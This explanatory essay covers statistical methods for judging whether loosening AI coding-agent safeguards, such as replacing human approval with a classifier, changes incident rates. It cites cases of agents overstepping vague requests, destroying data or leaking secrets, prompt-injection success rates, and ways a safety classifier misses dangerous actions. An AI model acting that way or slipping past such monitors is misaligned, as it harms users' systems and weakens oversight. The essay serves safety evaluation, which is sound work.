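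When the United States shortened the deferral again, from 12 months to three, the infection rate fell from 2.82 to 1.88 per 100,000 person-years, according to *Current advances in 2025*, a review by a committee of transfusion specialists. Infections were probably already falling for other reasons, so this simple before-and-after comparison doesn't show that relaxing the rule cut them by a third. A broader analysis in the same review found that hepatitis B and C also fell.

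### Allowing for an existing trend

An interrupted time series uses the trend before the relaxation to predict what would have happened without it. The analyst divides the record into months and adds a term for time to the regression:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × L

Here the rate changes by a factor of e^β₁ each month, and by a one-time factor of e^β₂ when the constraint is loosened. Adding another term allows the trend to change afterwards.

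Suppose minor incidents at the invented service had been falling by 3% a month because the underlying model kept improving, and a relaxation then raised them by 20%. If the company compared the 12 months before with the 12 months after, it would find a ratio of 1.2 × 0.97¹², or 0.83, and conclude that the service had become 17% safer. The time-series model would recover the 20% increase.

A before-and-after comparison works only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed at the same time. A new model released in the same week as the relaxation would ruin the estimate. The change also needs a clear date. Auto mode had no single start date for all users, because some had chosen it before the default changed in August 2026 and others could keep a different default afterward. The tighter setting was also loosening before the default changed. Anthropic found that the share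 of users with shell allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

If the periods before and after the change are equally long, the company needs about four times as many incidents to detect the same jump when it also estimates a trend. To detect a doubling of serious incidents, the invented service would need about six years of data on each side of the change instead of 18 months. Interrupted time series therefore work best for minor incidents and leading indicators, which are common enough to show a trend month by month.

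### Comparing users who chose different settings

If both settings are available at once, the company can compare them over the same months, so that new models and other changes that reach everyone affect the groups using each setting. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have had the same incident rate under the same setting, apart from differences the analyst has measured and adjusted for.

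People rarely choose a setting at random. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work in manual mode, which will make manual mode look less safe than it is. The table uses invented figures for one month of minor incidents to show how strong this effect could be.

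| Type of work | Tighter: sessions | Tighter: incidents | Looser: sessions | Looser: incidents | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live systems | 2 million | 400 | 0.5 million | 150 | 1.5 |
| Other work | 3 million | 120 | 4.5 million | 270 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 million | 520 | 5 million | 420 | 0.81 |

The looser setting is 50% riskier for each type of work, but it looks 19% safer overall because users chose the tighter setting for most work on live systems. Adding a term for the type of work to the regression would give the correct ratio of 1.5. The company can adjust only for differences it has recorded, and it may not know how careful each user is or whether they keep backups.

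Comparing the same person's sessions in the two modes removes stable differences between people, such as skill. If that person switches modes according to the task, differences between tasks can still bias the comparison.

This design is useful when the company can't control who gets which setting. The company can often run the comparison immediately on data it already has. The result should usually be treated as a reason to run a better test, unless the difference is too large for any plausible selection effect to explain.

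### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode is of this type. Another problem is that its percentages for serious unrequested harm are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. A model graded each of the sessions, which dated from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Multiplying each percentage by the share of sessions flagged in that mode would give a rate per session, but Anthropic did not publish those shares, so the table uses made-up shares.

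| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions flagged (invented) | 0.3% | 1% |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged harmful sessions per 10,000 sessions | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Auto mode looks 62% safer than manual mode among flagged sessions but 27% more dangerous per session. It is more dangerous per session whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4). If the pipeline flags them less often than manual sessions, auto mode's per-session advantage is larger than 62%.

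The flagging rates could differ for at least two reasons. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer, so each session has more chances to be flagged. A pipeline that treated the classifier's blocks as warning signs would also flag more auto mode sessions, many of them harmless because the block had worked. Flagging these harmless sessions would lower the harmful share of flagged sessions without making the average session safer.

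Publishing the flagging rates would not fully solve the problem, because the pipeline may miss some harmful sessions. Suppose the pipeline in the example above caught every seriously harmful session in auto mode but missed one in every 10,000 unflagged manual sessions. The manual rate would rise from 1.9 to 2.9 per 10,000, and auto mode would look safer again. Anthropic could check for missed harm by grading a random sample of unflagged sessions in each mode. If 30,000 sampled sessions in a mode contained no serious harm, the rule of three would imply, with 95% confidence, that the pipeline misses no more than about one per 10,000 unflagged sessions in that mode.

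Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, so the choice of severity threshold is less likely to explain it. However, the flagging could still distort the results at every level in the same direction.

### What public records can show

Public collections of incidents are even more heavily selected, because a case enters them only if someone discloses it and a curator finds it. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists 336 cases in which a generative AI system acted. The share with actual harm rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Most of the cases without actual harm are demonstrations of what could have gone wrong.

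Much of this difference in harm could come from the mix of real-use incidents and researcher reports in each group, rather than from autonomy making agents more dangerous. In the Registry's full catalogue of 487 records, 179 of the 202 attacks and failures observed in real use caused harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 demonstrations and weaknesses reported by researchers. Among the 336 cases, 33 of the 59 involving fully autonomous systems were observed in real use, compared with only 2 of the 25 involving approval-gated ones.

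Direct standardisation adjusts for differences in the mix of disclosure types. For each level of autonomy, the analyst calculates the share of each type of disclosure that involved harm, then averages those shares using the same mix of types for every level.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with harm, of the 336 | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |
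| Crude share | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Standardised share, all 487 records | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |
| Standardised share, the 336 records | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |

The third row gives the Registry's published figures, which are not directly comparable with the crude shares because the full catalogue includes robots and vehicles, and cases in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. The last row applies the same method to the 336 records, using the Registry's counts. The gap between the highest and lowest levels shrinks from 46 percentage points in the crude shares to 10 in this row, which shows how much of the pattern is due to the types of disclosure.

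The remaining gap doesn't measure the effect of autonomy either. The approval-gated figure depends mainly on two records, both involving harm. Standardising could also remove part of a real effect. If autonomous agents fail by themselves more often, they will have more failures in real use, and giving every level the same mix hides that difference. Most importantly, these figures are shares of records, so they would not change if the number of incidents and the number of demonstrations both doubled.

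A single source can shift the overall share of records with harm. That share was 24% among the 336 records, but it rose to 31% when the Registry's compilers removed 75 records from the largest source, a security research site, because none of those 75 involved harm. If that site had published less, AI agents would have looked more dangerous in the Registry.

Wang and colleagues studied a different sample of 695 incidents, all involving a failure or harm. They classified 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high, but they draw no conclusion from the difference, which could easily arise because far more people have used chatbots than autonomous agents. Their search also passed over 2,775 records. They checked 280 of these and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones.

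Wang and colleagues identified 12 types of failure, such as an agent exceeding its instructions or a user being unable to undo what it did. All 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in very different proportions. Of the 60 incidents in which someone could see the problem but had no chance to stop it in time, 54 were at high autonomy. Of the 54 cases of unhealthy dependence on the AI system, 49 were at low autonomy. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since a user who isn't involved at each step has fewer chances to intervene. A company that checks whether a looser setting is safe should still count these types separately, because the total could stay the same while failures shift from errors that users can correct to damage that they can't.

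Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes rather than whether one occurs. Their data don't support that claim. They found every type of failure at both autonomy levels, so neither level eliminates any type, but lower autonomy could still make some or all of them much rarer. Testing this would require exposure figures for each level, which the databases do not have.

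### Staged rollouts

A company that loosens a constraint for one group before another can use a difference-in-differences comparison. It calculates the change in the incident rate for the group that switched and divides it by the change for the group that is still waiting:

rate ratio = (after ÷ before in the group that switched) ÷ (after ÷ before in the group still waiting)

Suppose two groups at the invented service have the same exposure throughout. Minor incidents rise from 500 to 660 a month in the group that switched to the looser setting (a ratio of 1.32) and from 500 to 550 in the group still waiting (a ratio of 1.10). The estimated effect of the looser setting is 1.32 ÷ 1.10, or 1.2. The 10% rise in the waiting group could have come from a new model or a new kind of attack, and dividing by 1.10 removes that effect from the estimate.

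The comparison assumes that the two groups' incident rates would have changed by the same proportion without the relaxation, so the rates can differ at the start. The company can check this assumption by comparing the groups' trends over the preceding months, if there are enough incidents to show a trend. The assumption is doubtful if the company chose the first group because its incidents had recently been unusually low or high, since that group's rate would probably have moved back towards its average anyway.

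Anthropic's schedule for auto mode made this kind of comparison possible. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans first, while customers on the Enterprise plan and those using Claude Code through the API or cloud providers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how incident rates changed in the two groups. Some users in both groups had already chosen auto mode, which would weaken the contrast. Large businesses also differ from individual users in ways that could make their incident rates change differently, for example if a new feature reached only one group.

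If a rollout has several waves, the company should compare each new group with users who are still on the tighter setting. Groups that switched earlier are a poor comparison because their rates may still be changing as users get used to the looser setting and stop checking the agent's work.

The estimate combines four counts, and each adds uncertainty. Its standard error on the log scale is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

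where a, b, c and d are the four incident counts. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 1.01 to 1.42, even though the comparison includes more than 2,000 minor incidents. For serious incidents, the company would need about 36 expected incidents in each group before the relaxation to detect a doubling with 80% power. Each group has half the traffic and averages one serious incident every two months, so this would take six years before the change and another six after it.

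A staged rollout is still worthwhile if the company can't randomise, for instance because a contract requires it to give some customers notice. It also limits the damage if the looser setting turns out to be dangerous. But the waiting group has to keep the tighter setting until the comparison is finished. If the second wave follows a month after the first, the company will have one month of data for comparing the two settings.

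### Randomised rollouts

In a randomised rollout, the company randomly decides who gets the looser setting and compares the two groups over the same period. On average, this spreads careful users, dangerous projects and everything else that affects risk evenly between the groups, including things that nobody has measured. The company can then calculate a simple rate ratio without predicting a trend or listing every difference between users.

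A company comparing looser and tighter settings should usually randomise whole organisations rather than individual users or sessions. Colleagues often share databases, so an agent with the looser setting could destroy data belonging to someone with the tighter one. Randomising by organisation reduces this problem but also makes incidents within each group less independent, so the company needs more data.

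The company should compare people by the setting it assigned to them, even if some of them later switch. Comparing them by the setting they used would bring back the self-selection that randomisation removed. However, people who ignore their assignment make the measured effect smaller. Suppose that changing the default affects only 40% of accounts, because the rest have already loosened their settings or go back to the old ones, and that the risk doubles for those 40%. The measured rate ratio will be about 1.4 instead of 2. To detect a ratio of 1.4, the company needs 92 expected incidents in the tighter group, compared with 18 for a ratio of 2.

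Even with randomisation, the company needs to look for incidents in the same way in both groups and allow enough time for late reports. Otherwise, it may find a larger share of the incidents in one group than in the other.

It also doesn't produce any additional incidents to analyse. The invented service has one serious incident a month across all its users, however it divides them. If a fraction f of sessions gets the looser setting, the square-root method gives the expected number of incidents at the old rate that the whole service needs for 80% power:

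total = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (4 × f × (1 − f) × (√R − 1)²)

where R is the true rate ratio. The table applies this to a doubling of serious incidents, assuming that everyone keeps the assigned setting and all incidents are independent.

| Share of sessions with the looser setting | Time needed | Extra serious incidents by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 years | 18 |
| 10% | 8 years | 10 |
| 1% | 76 years | 9 |

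An equal split gives the fastest answer, but by the end the relaxation will have caused about 18 additional destroyed databases. Giving the looser setting to only 10% of sessions reduces this to about 10, but the test takes more than twice as long. With 1%, almost nobody is exposed at any one time, but in practice the company will never get an answer. If the default affected only 40% of accounts, as in the earlier example, even an equal split would take about 15 years.

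With an equal split, detecting a doubling in minor incidents would take about a day, while detecting a doubling in extreme incidents would take about 300 years. A company that still controls who gets a looser setting should randomise it if it can, because the result for minor incidents will be far more trustworthy than one from users who chose their own settings. For serious incidents, a few months of randomised data will support only a wide interval, but differences between users will no longer be a reason to doubt it. In its controlled study with paid testers, Anthropic avoided the shortage of incidents by deliberately inserting dangerous commands.

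## Ruling out other causes of a change in the incident rate

A confounder is something that affects the incident rate and also differs between the looser and tighter settings, so its effect is easy to mistake for that of the setting. Randomising who gets the looser setting removes most confounders at once. A company that compared two periods, or let users choose their own settings, has to look for confounders one by one and work out whether each could have made the looser setting look safer or more dangerous than it is.

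### Experienced users choose looser settings

People give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. If experienced users also have fewer accidents, the looser setting will look safer than it is.

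Like the habit of keeping the tighter setting for work on live systems, this bias can be strong enough to reverse the result. In the invented example below, loosening the constraint raises the incident rate by 50% for both groups of users. (These incidents are more common than the invented service's serious tier.)

| | Experienced users | New users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tighter sessions | 10% | 90% | 100% |
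| Share of looser sessions | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Incidents per 10 million tighter sessions | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Incidents per 10 million looser sessions | 1.5 | 15 | 2.85 |

The overall rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 under the tighter setting and 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.85 under the looser one. The rate ratio is therefore 0.31, so the looser setting looks 69% safer even though it is more dangerous for everyone.

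A short formula gives the size of the bias for any confounder with two groups. If one group is g times as risky as the other, and makes up a share p_L of looser sessions and p_T of tighter ones, then

apparent ratio = true ratio × (1 + p_L × (g − 1)) ÷ (1 + p_T × (g − 1))

In the table, new users are the riskier group, so g is 10, p_L is 0.1 and p_T is 0.9. The formula gives 1.5 × 1.9 ÷ 9.1, which is again 0.31.

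Anthropic's figures suggest a milder split than 90% and 10%. Suppose new and experienced users each account for half of all sessions (an invented figure), and that new users run without approval in 20% of their sessions and experienced users in 40%. New users then produce a third of the looser sessions and 57% of the tighter ones. With the same tenfold gap in risk, the apparent ratio would be 0.98, so the 50% increase would disappear almost completely.

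A tenfold gap is probably too large. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how well each user understood the task in about 400,000 sessions. Novices' sessions failed outright 23% of the time, compared with 8% or 9% for users of intermediate skill or better. Incidents may not follow the same pattern, because they differ from failed tasks and because skill at a task differs from time spent with the tool. If they did, g would be about 2.7, and a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.2.

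The company can check for this problem before any incident occurs by comparing the mix of users under each setting in its session records. If the mixes differ, it should calculate the rate ratio separately for each level of experience and then combine the results. This makes the estimate less precise. In the table, few experienced users remain under the tighter setting and few new users have the looser one, so the company would need about 2.4 times as many sessions as in an evenly split randomised rollout for the same precision.

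People also loosen permissions for reasons other than experience. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed a broader group of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 82% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81% if the access had clear limits. An agent in an isolated test environment can do little damage whatever its permissions, so these habits also make looser permissions look safer than they are.

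Fatigue and deadlines also lead people to loosen permissions. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". Rushed work probably goes wrong more often under any setting, which would make looser permissions look more dangerous than they are. A company can record whether a session ran in an isolated environment, but it will rarely know whether the user was in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so the percentages are more useful for finding possible confounders than for calculating the size of the bias.

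### A new model arrives at the same time

A developer has good reason to loosen constraints when it has a better model. In August 2026, Anthropic promoted auto mode partly as a way to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks. If the new model makes fewer mistakes, it can hide the harm from loosening the constraints. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model cuts incidents by 40% and a looser constraint raises them by 50%. The incident rate will fall by 10% (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9), when it would have fallen by 40% if the developer had kept the constraint. The new model could also make the looser constraint look more harmful than it is, because a more capable model may do more damage when it goes wrong.

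The choice of model can matter far more than the permission setting. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, tested coding agents with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded in a mode that reviews the agent's actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed. In this test, a customer who switched from the reviewed OpenAI model to an unchecked Anthropic one would have seen far fewer successful attacks despite removing a safeguard.

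Better performance and looser supervision can also occur together without one causing the other. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff's success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that intervening less made the agent more successful.

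The new model may explain the change if the incident rate shifted when the model came out rather than when the constraint was loosened, or if it shifted just as much for people who kept the tighter setting. To separate the two effects, the company needs sessions with the new model under both settings. If the model and the setting always changed together, no amount of data can separate their effects. Leaving a few weeks between the two changes is enough for minor incidents, but for serious ones the company would have to keep a large group on the tighter setting with the new model for years.

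### New safeguards and new monitoring

A careful company adds safeguards when it removes a constraint. Auto mode, for example, replaces human approval with a classifier, but it also has rules against sending code or secrets outside the company, which the classifier is meant never to waive. Probes scan incoming material for hidden instructions, and another check looks for unsaved work before commands that could discard it. An incident count from auto mode therefore measures the combined effect of removing human approval and adding all these safeguards.

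That is the right measure for deciding whether to keep the package. It would be misleading as evidence that human approval was unnecessary, or as a guide for another company that planned to drop approval without adding the safeguards. The same problem arises if the developer later cites the looser setting's good record to justify removing a safeguard to save money.

Counting incidents by type can help separate the effect of the new safeguards from the effect of loosening the constraint. If the rule against sending data outside works, leaks should fall. If removing human approval does harm, incidents that the new safeguards don't address should rise. These changes could offset each other in the total. Introducing the safeguards first and loosening the constraint later would separate the effects most clearly.

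Unlike new safeguards, new monitoring usually raises the recorded incident rate, because the company finds a larger share of incidents. If that share rose from 40% to 60% for minor incidents at the invented service, the recorded rate would rise by half with no additional harm. Only the new monitor would have found most of the added incidents, and many would be too mild for customers to notice.

The company can check by running the new monitor over stored logs from the tighter period. If it did not keep those logs, it can instead compare how many incidents customers reported themselves in each period. This comparison can undercount incidents in the looser period, because customers may stop reporting incidents once the company starts alerting them first.

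### Users attempt harder tasks

People give harder tasks to an agent that no longer has to wait for them, and harder tasks give it more chances to do damage. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions its customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex ones. Looser supervision therefore tends to go with harder work, which makes looser supervision look more dangerous. Anthropic suggests that the complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, which would make looser supervision look safer.

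The mix of tasks also changes for reasons unrelated to permissions. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. If operating software were five times as risky as other work (an invented figure), this shift alone would raise the incident rate by 18%, by the formula above.

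The mix of users can change just as quickly. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter over the same weeks, and Anthropic suspected this was partly because new users had joined and people had gone from holiday hobby projects back to office work. Someone comparing data from before and after a new setting was introduced around that time could easily mistake these changes for the setting's effect.

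If tasks were getting harder anyway, the company should adjust for task difficulty. But if users attempted harder tasks because the constraints were loosened, the resulting incidents are part of the effect of loosening them. Adjusting for difficulty would hide that harm, just as dividing incidents by the number of actions can.

Data from people who kept the tighter setting can help separate the two. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of sessions that involve operating software starts at 14% in both groups, then rises to 21% in the tighter group and 30% in the looser one. The rise to 21% is the background trend. If both groups would otherwise have followed that trend, the relaxation caused the other nine points, which raise the looser group's incident rate by a further 20%. The company should include that 20% in its estimate of the relaxation's effect, and could separately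 report the change in risk for tasks of the same type.

### Attackers adapt or move

Some incidents are deliberate, and attackers can choose which setting to target. Suppose attackers cause 100 minor incidents a month at the invented service, split evenly between two groups of customers, and the company loosens a constraint for one group. If attackers then shift 20 of those incidents from the tighter group to the looser one, the looser group will have 70 and the tighter group 30. The rate ratio is 2.3, although the total hasn't changed.

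Attackers may move from the tighter setting to the looser one, which would lower incidents under the first while raising them under the second. The company should therefore track the combined total as well as the ratio. An unchanged total would suggest that the attackers had only moved. If the total rose, the easier target had probably attracted new attackers or made existing ones more successful.

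Traffic researchers face a related problem called spillover. Red light cameras and the publicity around them can change how people drive at junctions without cameras, according to the review *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*. The review recommends choosing comparison sites outside the area the publicity reaches. An AI company could similarly use a comparison group that attackers can't easily reach or join, such as businesses whose accounts it has vetted. It would also need to count accidents and attacks separately, because only attackers deliberately move between groups.

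Attackers need time to learn what a new setting allows, so figures from the first months will make it look safer than it will turn out to be. The Trajectory Labs attacks, for example, had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Their near-total failure against newer models is weak evidence of how attackers would fare after months of studying a company's current system. If malicious incidents keep rising month after month without further changes to the product, attackers may be adapting, and an average over the whole period will understate the current risk.

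### Loosening after quiet spells, tightening after bad ones

Companies are more likely to loosen constraints when nothing has gone wrong lately. Incidents then tend to return to their usual rate even if the change had no effect, which distorts a before-and-after comparison. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can also make a useless filter seem to work if the filter is added after a bad month.

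As the rule of three implies, the invented service has a 5% chance of going three months without a serious incident. Suppose the company loosens a constraint after such a period and the change has no effect. The company should still expect three serious incidents in the next three months. If that happens, the count will rise from zero to three, and the looser constraint will seem to have caused all three incidents.

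If incidents average one a month, a given three-month period has about a 5% chance of having none, but a company that waits for such a period will eventually get one. The average wait is e³ − 1 months, or about 19, even if the service never becomes any safer.

Less extreme rules also create false effects. The table shows what would happen if the company reviewed each quarter and then made a change that had no effect.

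| What prompts the change | Average serious incidents in that quarter | Expected in the next quarter | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen after no more than 1 incident | 0.75 | 3 | Loosening quadruples the rate |
| Tighten after 6 or more incidents | 6.6 | 3 | Tightening cuts the rate by 55% |

Both errors make tighter constraints look better than they are. Individual users may also make the second error. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. If their next few sessions went well, they might credit the tighter permissions, even though most sessions go well under either setting.

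Research on speed cameras shows how much this problem can affect published results. Authorities tend to put cameras where collisions have been unusually frequent, so collisions at those sites would often have fallen anyway. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, note that earlier estimates ranged from no effect to a 55% fall. They attribute this variation partly to differences between places and partly to the methods used. After adjusting for how authorities in England had chosen the sites, they estimated a 15% fall.

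The adjustment can be controversial. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that the analyst Finney attributed the entire fall in deaths and serious injuries at mobile-camera sites to regression to the mean. Allsop used a similar method on data from fixed cameras and concluded that they did reduce injuries. The RAC Foundation's *Cameras save lives* reports that he also accepted that an earlier estimate, of about 800 fewer deaths and serious injuries a year in Britain, was too high. Cameras can therefore be useful even if a simple before-and-after comparison greatly exaggerates their effect, and the same could be true of an AI constraint.

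A company should suspect regression to the mean if the incident rate was far below its long-run average just before the relaxation and then returned to that average. The simplest check is to leave out the quiet spell that prompted the decision and use the years before it as the baseline. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods in which nobody intervened. The company could look at earlier quiet spells after which it left the constraints unchanged. If incidents also returned to their usual rate after those spells, a similar return after the relaxation is not evidence that the relaxation was unsafe. A company can largely avoid the problem by fixing the date of a relaxation well in advance.

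Leaving out the quiet spell can make the baseline too high, which would hide harm from the relaxation. Three months without an incident are about 4.5 times as likely if the true rate has halved as if it has stayed the same, so the service may really have become safer, perhaps because of a better model. It makes sense to report the result both with and without the quiet spell in the baseline.

### Too few incidents to adjust for everything

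Serious incidents are too rare for the company to put all these confounders into one regression. Statisticians judge whether a model has enough data partly by its events per variable, which *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines as the smaller of the number of events and the number of non-events, divided by the number of parameters that the model estimates. For rare harms, the smaller number is the number of incidents, so adding harmless sessions does not increase the events per variable.

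A modest model for the invented service would need eight coefficients: one for the setting, one for the user's experience, two to distinguish three versions of the AI model, three for four types of work, and one for a trend over time. In the earlier example, the service had 12 serious incidents in the tighter year and 18 in the looser one, which is fewer than four per coefficient. Meeting the common minimum of ten per coefficient would require 80 incidents, or nearly seven years of data at one a month.

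Ten events per variable isn't a precise threshold. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) describes three earlier simulation studies. One supported the rule, one found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and one found that substantial problems could persist above ten. The paper's own simulations showed that the standard method tends to exaggerate effects in small samples. Adding non-events reduced the exaggeration somewhat, but the simulations tested at most nine non-events for each event. The invented service already has about 10 million harmless sessions for every serious incident, so more would add almost nothing.

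A regression can also fail if a group has no incidents, which will happen often. If the company expects half an incident among experienced users under the tighter setting, the chance of seeing none is 61%. The standard method's estimate of the effect may then be infinite, and the software will print an arbitrary number. Firth's correction, a standard adjustment, prevents infinite estimates and removes most of the exaggeration that van Smeden and colleagues found. The confidence interval will still be wide because there are so few incidents.

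This mistake is easy to make when planning a study. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* describes a medical team that planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 of the team's 115 patients had the outcome it was studying, and its model had six variables, which left three events per variable. The researchers acknowledged that this was too few and presented the model as exploratory. A company that counts sessions instead of incidents would make the same error on a far larger scale.

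Adjusting for several variables works well when the outcome is common. In its study of expertise, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation. It could do this because between 15% and 33% of sessions met its strictest definition of success. At the invented service's rate, 400,000 sessions, the number in the study, would contain an average of 0.04 serious incidents, too few for such a comparison.

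One partial solution is to model which sessions get the looser setting instead of which have an incident. This model can include many variables, because both settings are common. It gives each session a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a session of that kind would use the looser setting. The company then compares incidents under the two settings among sessions with similar scores. Graham and colleagues combined such a model with one for collisions, so that their estimate would be valid if either model was right. The method works only if the company has measured all the important confounders and every kind of session has some chance of each setting. The result will still be imprecise, because the method doesn't increase the number of incidents.

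If there are only enough incidents to adjust for one confounder, adjusting for it can make the estimate worse. Suppose a relaxation has no effect, but the mix of users multiplies the apparent ratio by 0.65 and the mix of tasks multiplies it by 1.5. The two biases nearly cancel, so the unadjusted ratio is 0.98. A company that adjusts only for the mix of users will get 1.5 and conclude that the relaxation raised the risk by half.

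If the company can't fit a full model, it can estimate how much confounders could have shifted the result. It can calculate p_L and p_T precisely from session records and estimate g from minor incidents, although a group prone to minor incidents may not be equally prone to serious ones. In the example with 12 and 18 serious incidents, the ratio per user was 1.25, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.6. If confounders could plausibly have multiplied the ratio by 0.8 to 1.2, the range widens to about 0.5 to 3.2.

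## Getting evidence before serious incidents occur

Serious incidents are too rare to show quickly whether loosening a constraint was safe, so a company also needs evidence it can collect without waiting for them. It can plant dangerous actions and see which ones its safeguards catch, count near misses, replay old sessions under the looser setting, or estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe. These methods can give results within days or weeks, but they all measure something other than serious harm.

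### Planted tests

A planted test is a dangerous action or request that someone inserts on purpose, with no real harm possible, to see whether a safeguard catches it. Because testers create the rare events themselves, they can make the sample as large as their budget allows. Suppose the company running the hypothetical coding-agent service wants to know whether a looser safeguard misses 10% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. It needs about 340 planted commands under each setting, according to the formula for comparing two proportions, and could probably run them all in a day.

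Anthropic ran a planted test before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which recorded their decisions. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

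| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Both judged the same commands, so the comparison is paired, and only the 806 commands on which they disagreed show which did better. The classifier alone stopped 800 of these, and people alone stopped 6. (Anthropic published these two counts and the totals. The other counts follow by subtraction.) If people and the classifier were equally good, the disagreements would split about evenly, and chance can't explain a split this uneven. The difference in the share stopped is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 73 to 78.

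The table also shows that adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. People caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

These results are harder to apply outside the study. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the average depends on how long the sessions ran. Someone who reads every prompt attentively could block a far larger share. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that promoted the change.

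The planted commands may have been unusually easy for the classifier. In its March 2026 report on building auto mode, Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most cases, it had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A dangerous command planted in place of an ordinary prompt is less likely to appear to have the user's consent.

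The March report shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then someone has to notice and label it. The 1,000 synthetic cases were attempts to send private data outside the company.

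| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases, March 2026 | 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Commands planted in testers' sessions, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |

The interval for the real cases is wide because there are only 52 of them, of which the classifier missed about nine (17%). Even the interval's lower end is above the synthetic rate. The synthetic set covers only data leaks, so the gap could reflect the type of danger as much as the difference between real and artificial cases. The real set is also biased because it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", and it is the better guide to what happens when an agent oversteps a vague request, though it comes from an earlier version of the classifier.

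A planted test should also include harmless actions, since a safeguard that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The classifier first runs a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower check that reviews whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the miss rate on the real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Adding the slower check therefore loosened the constraint, and planted tests are well suited to measuring this kind of trade-off.

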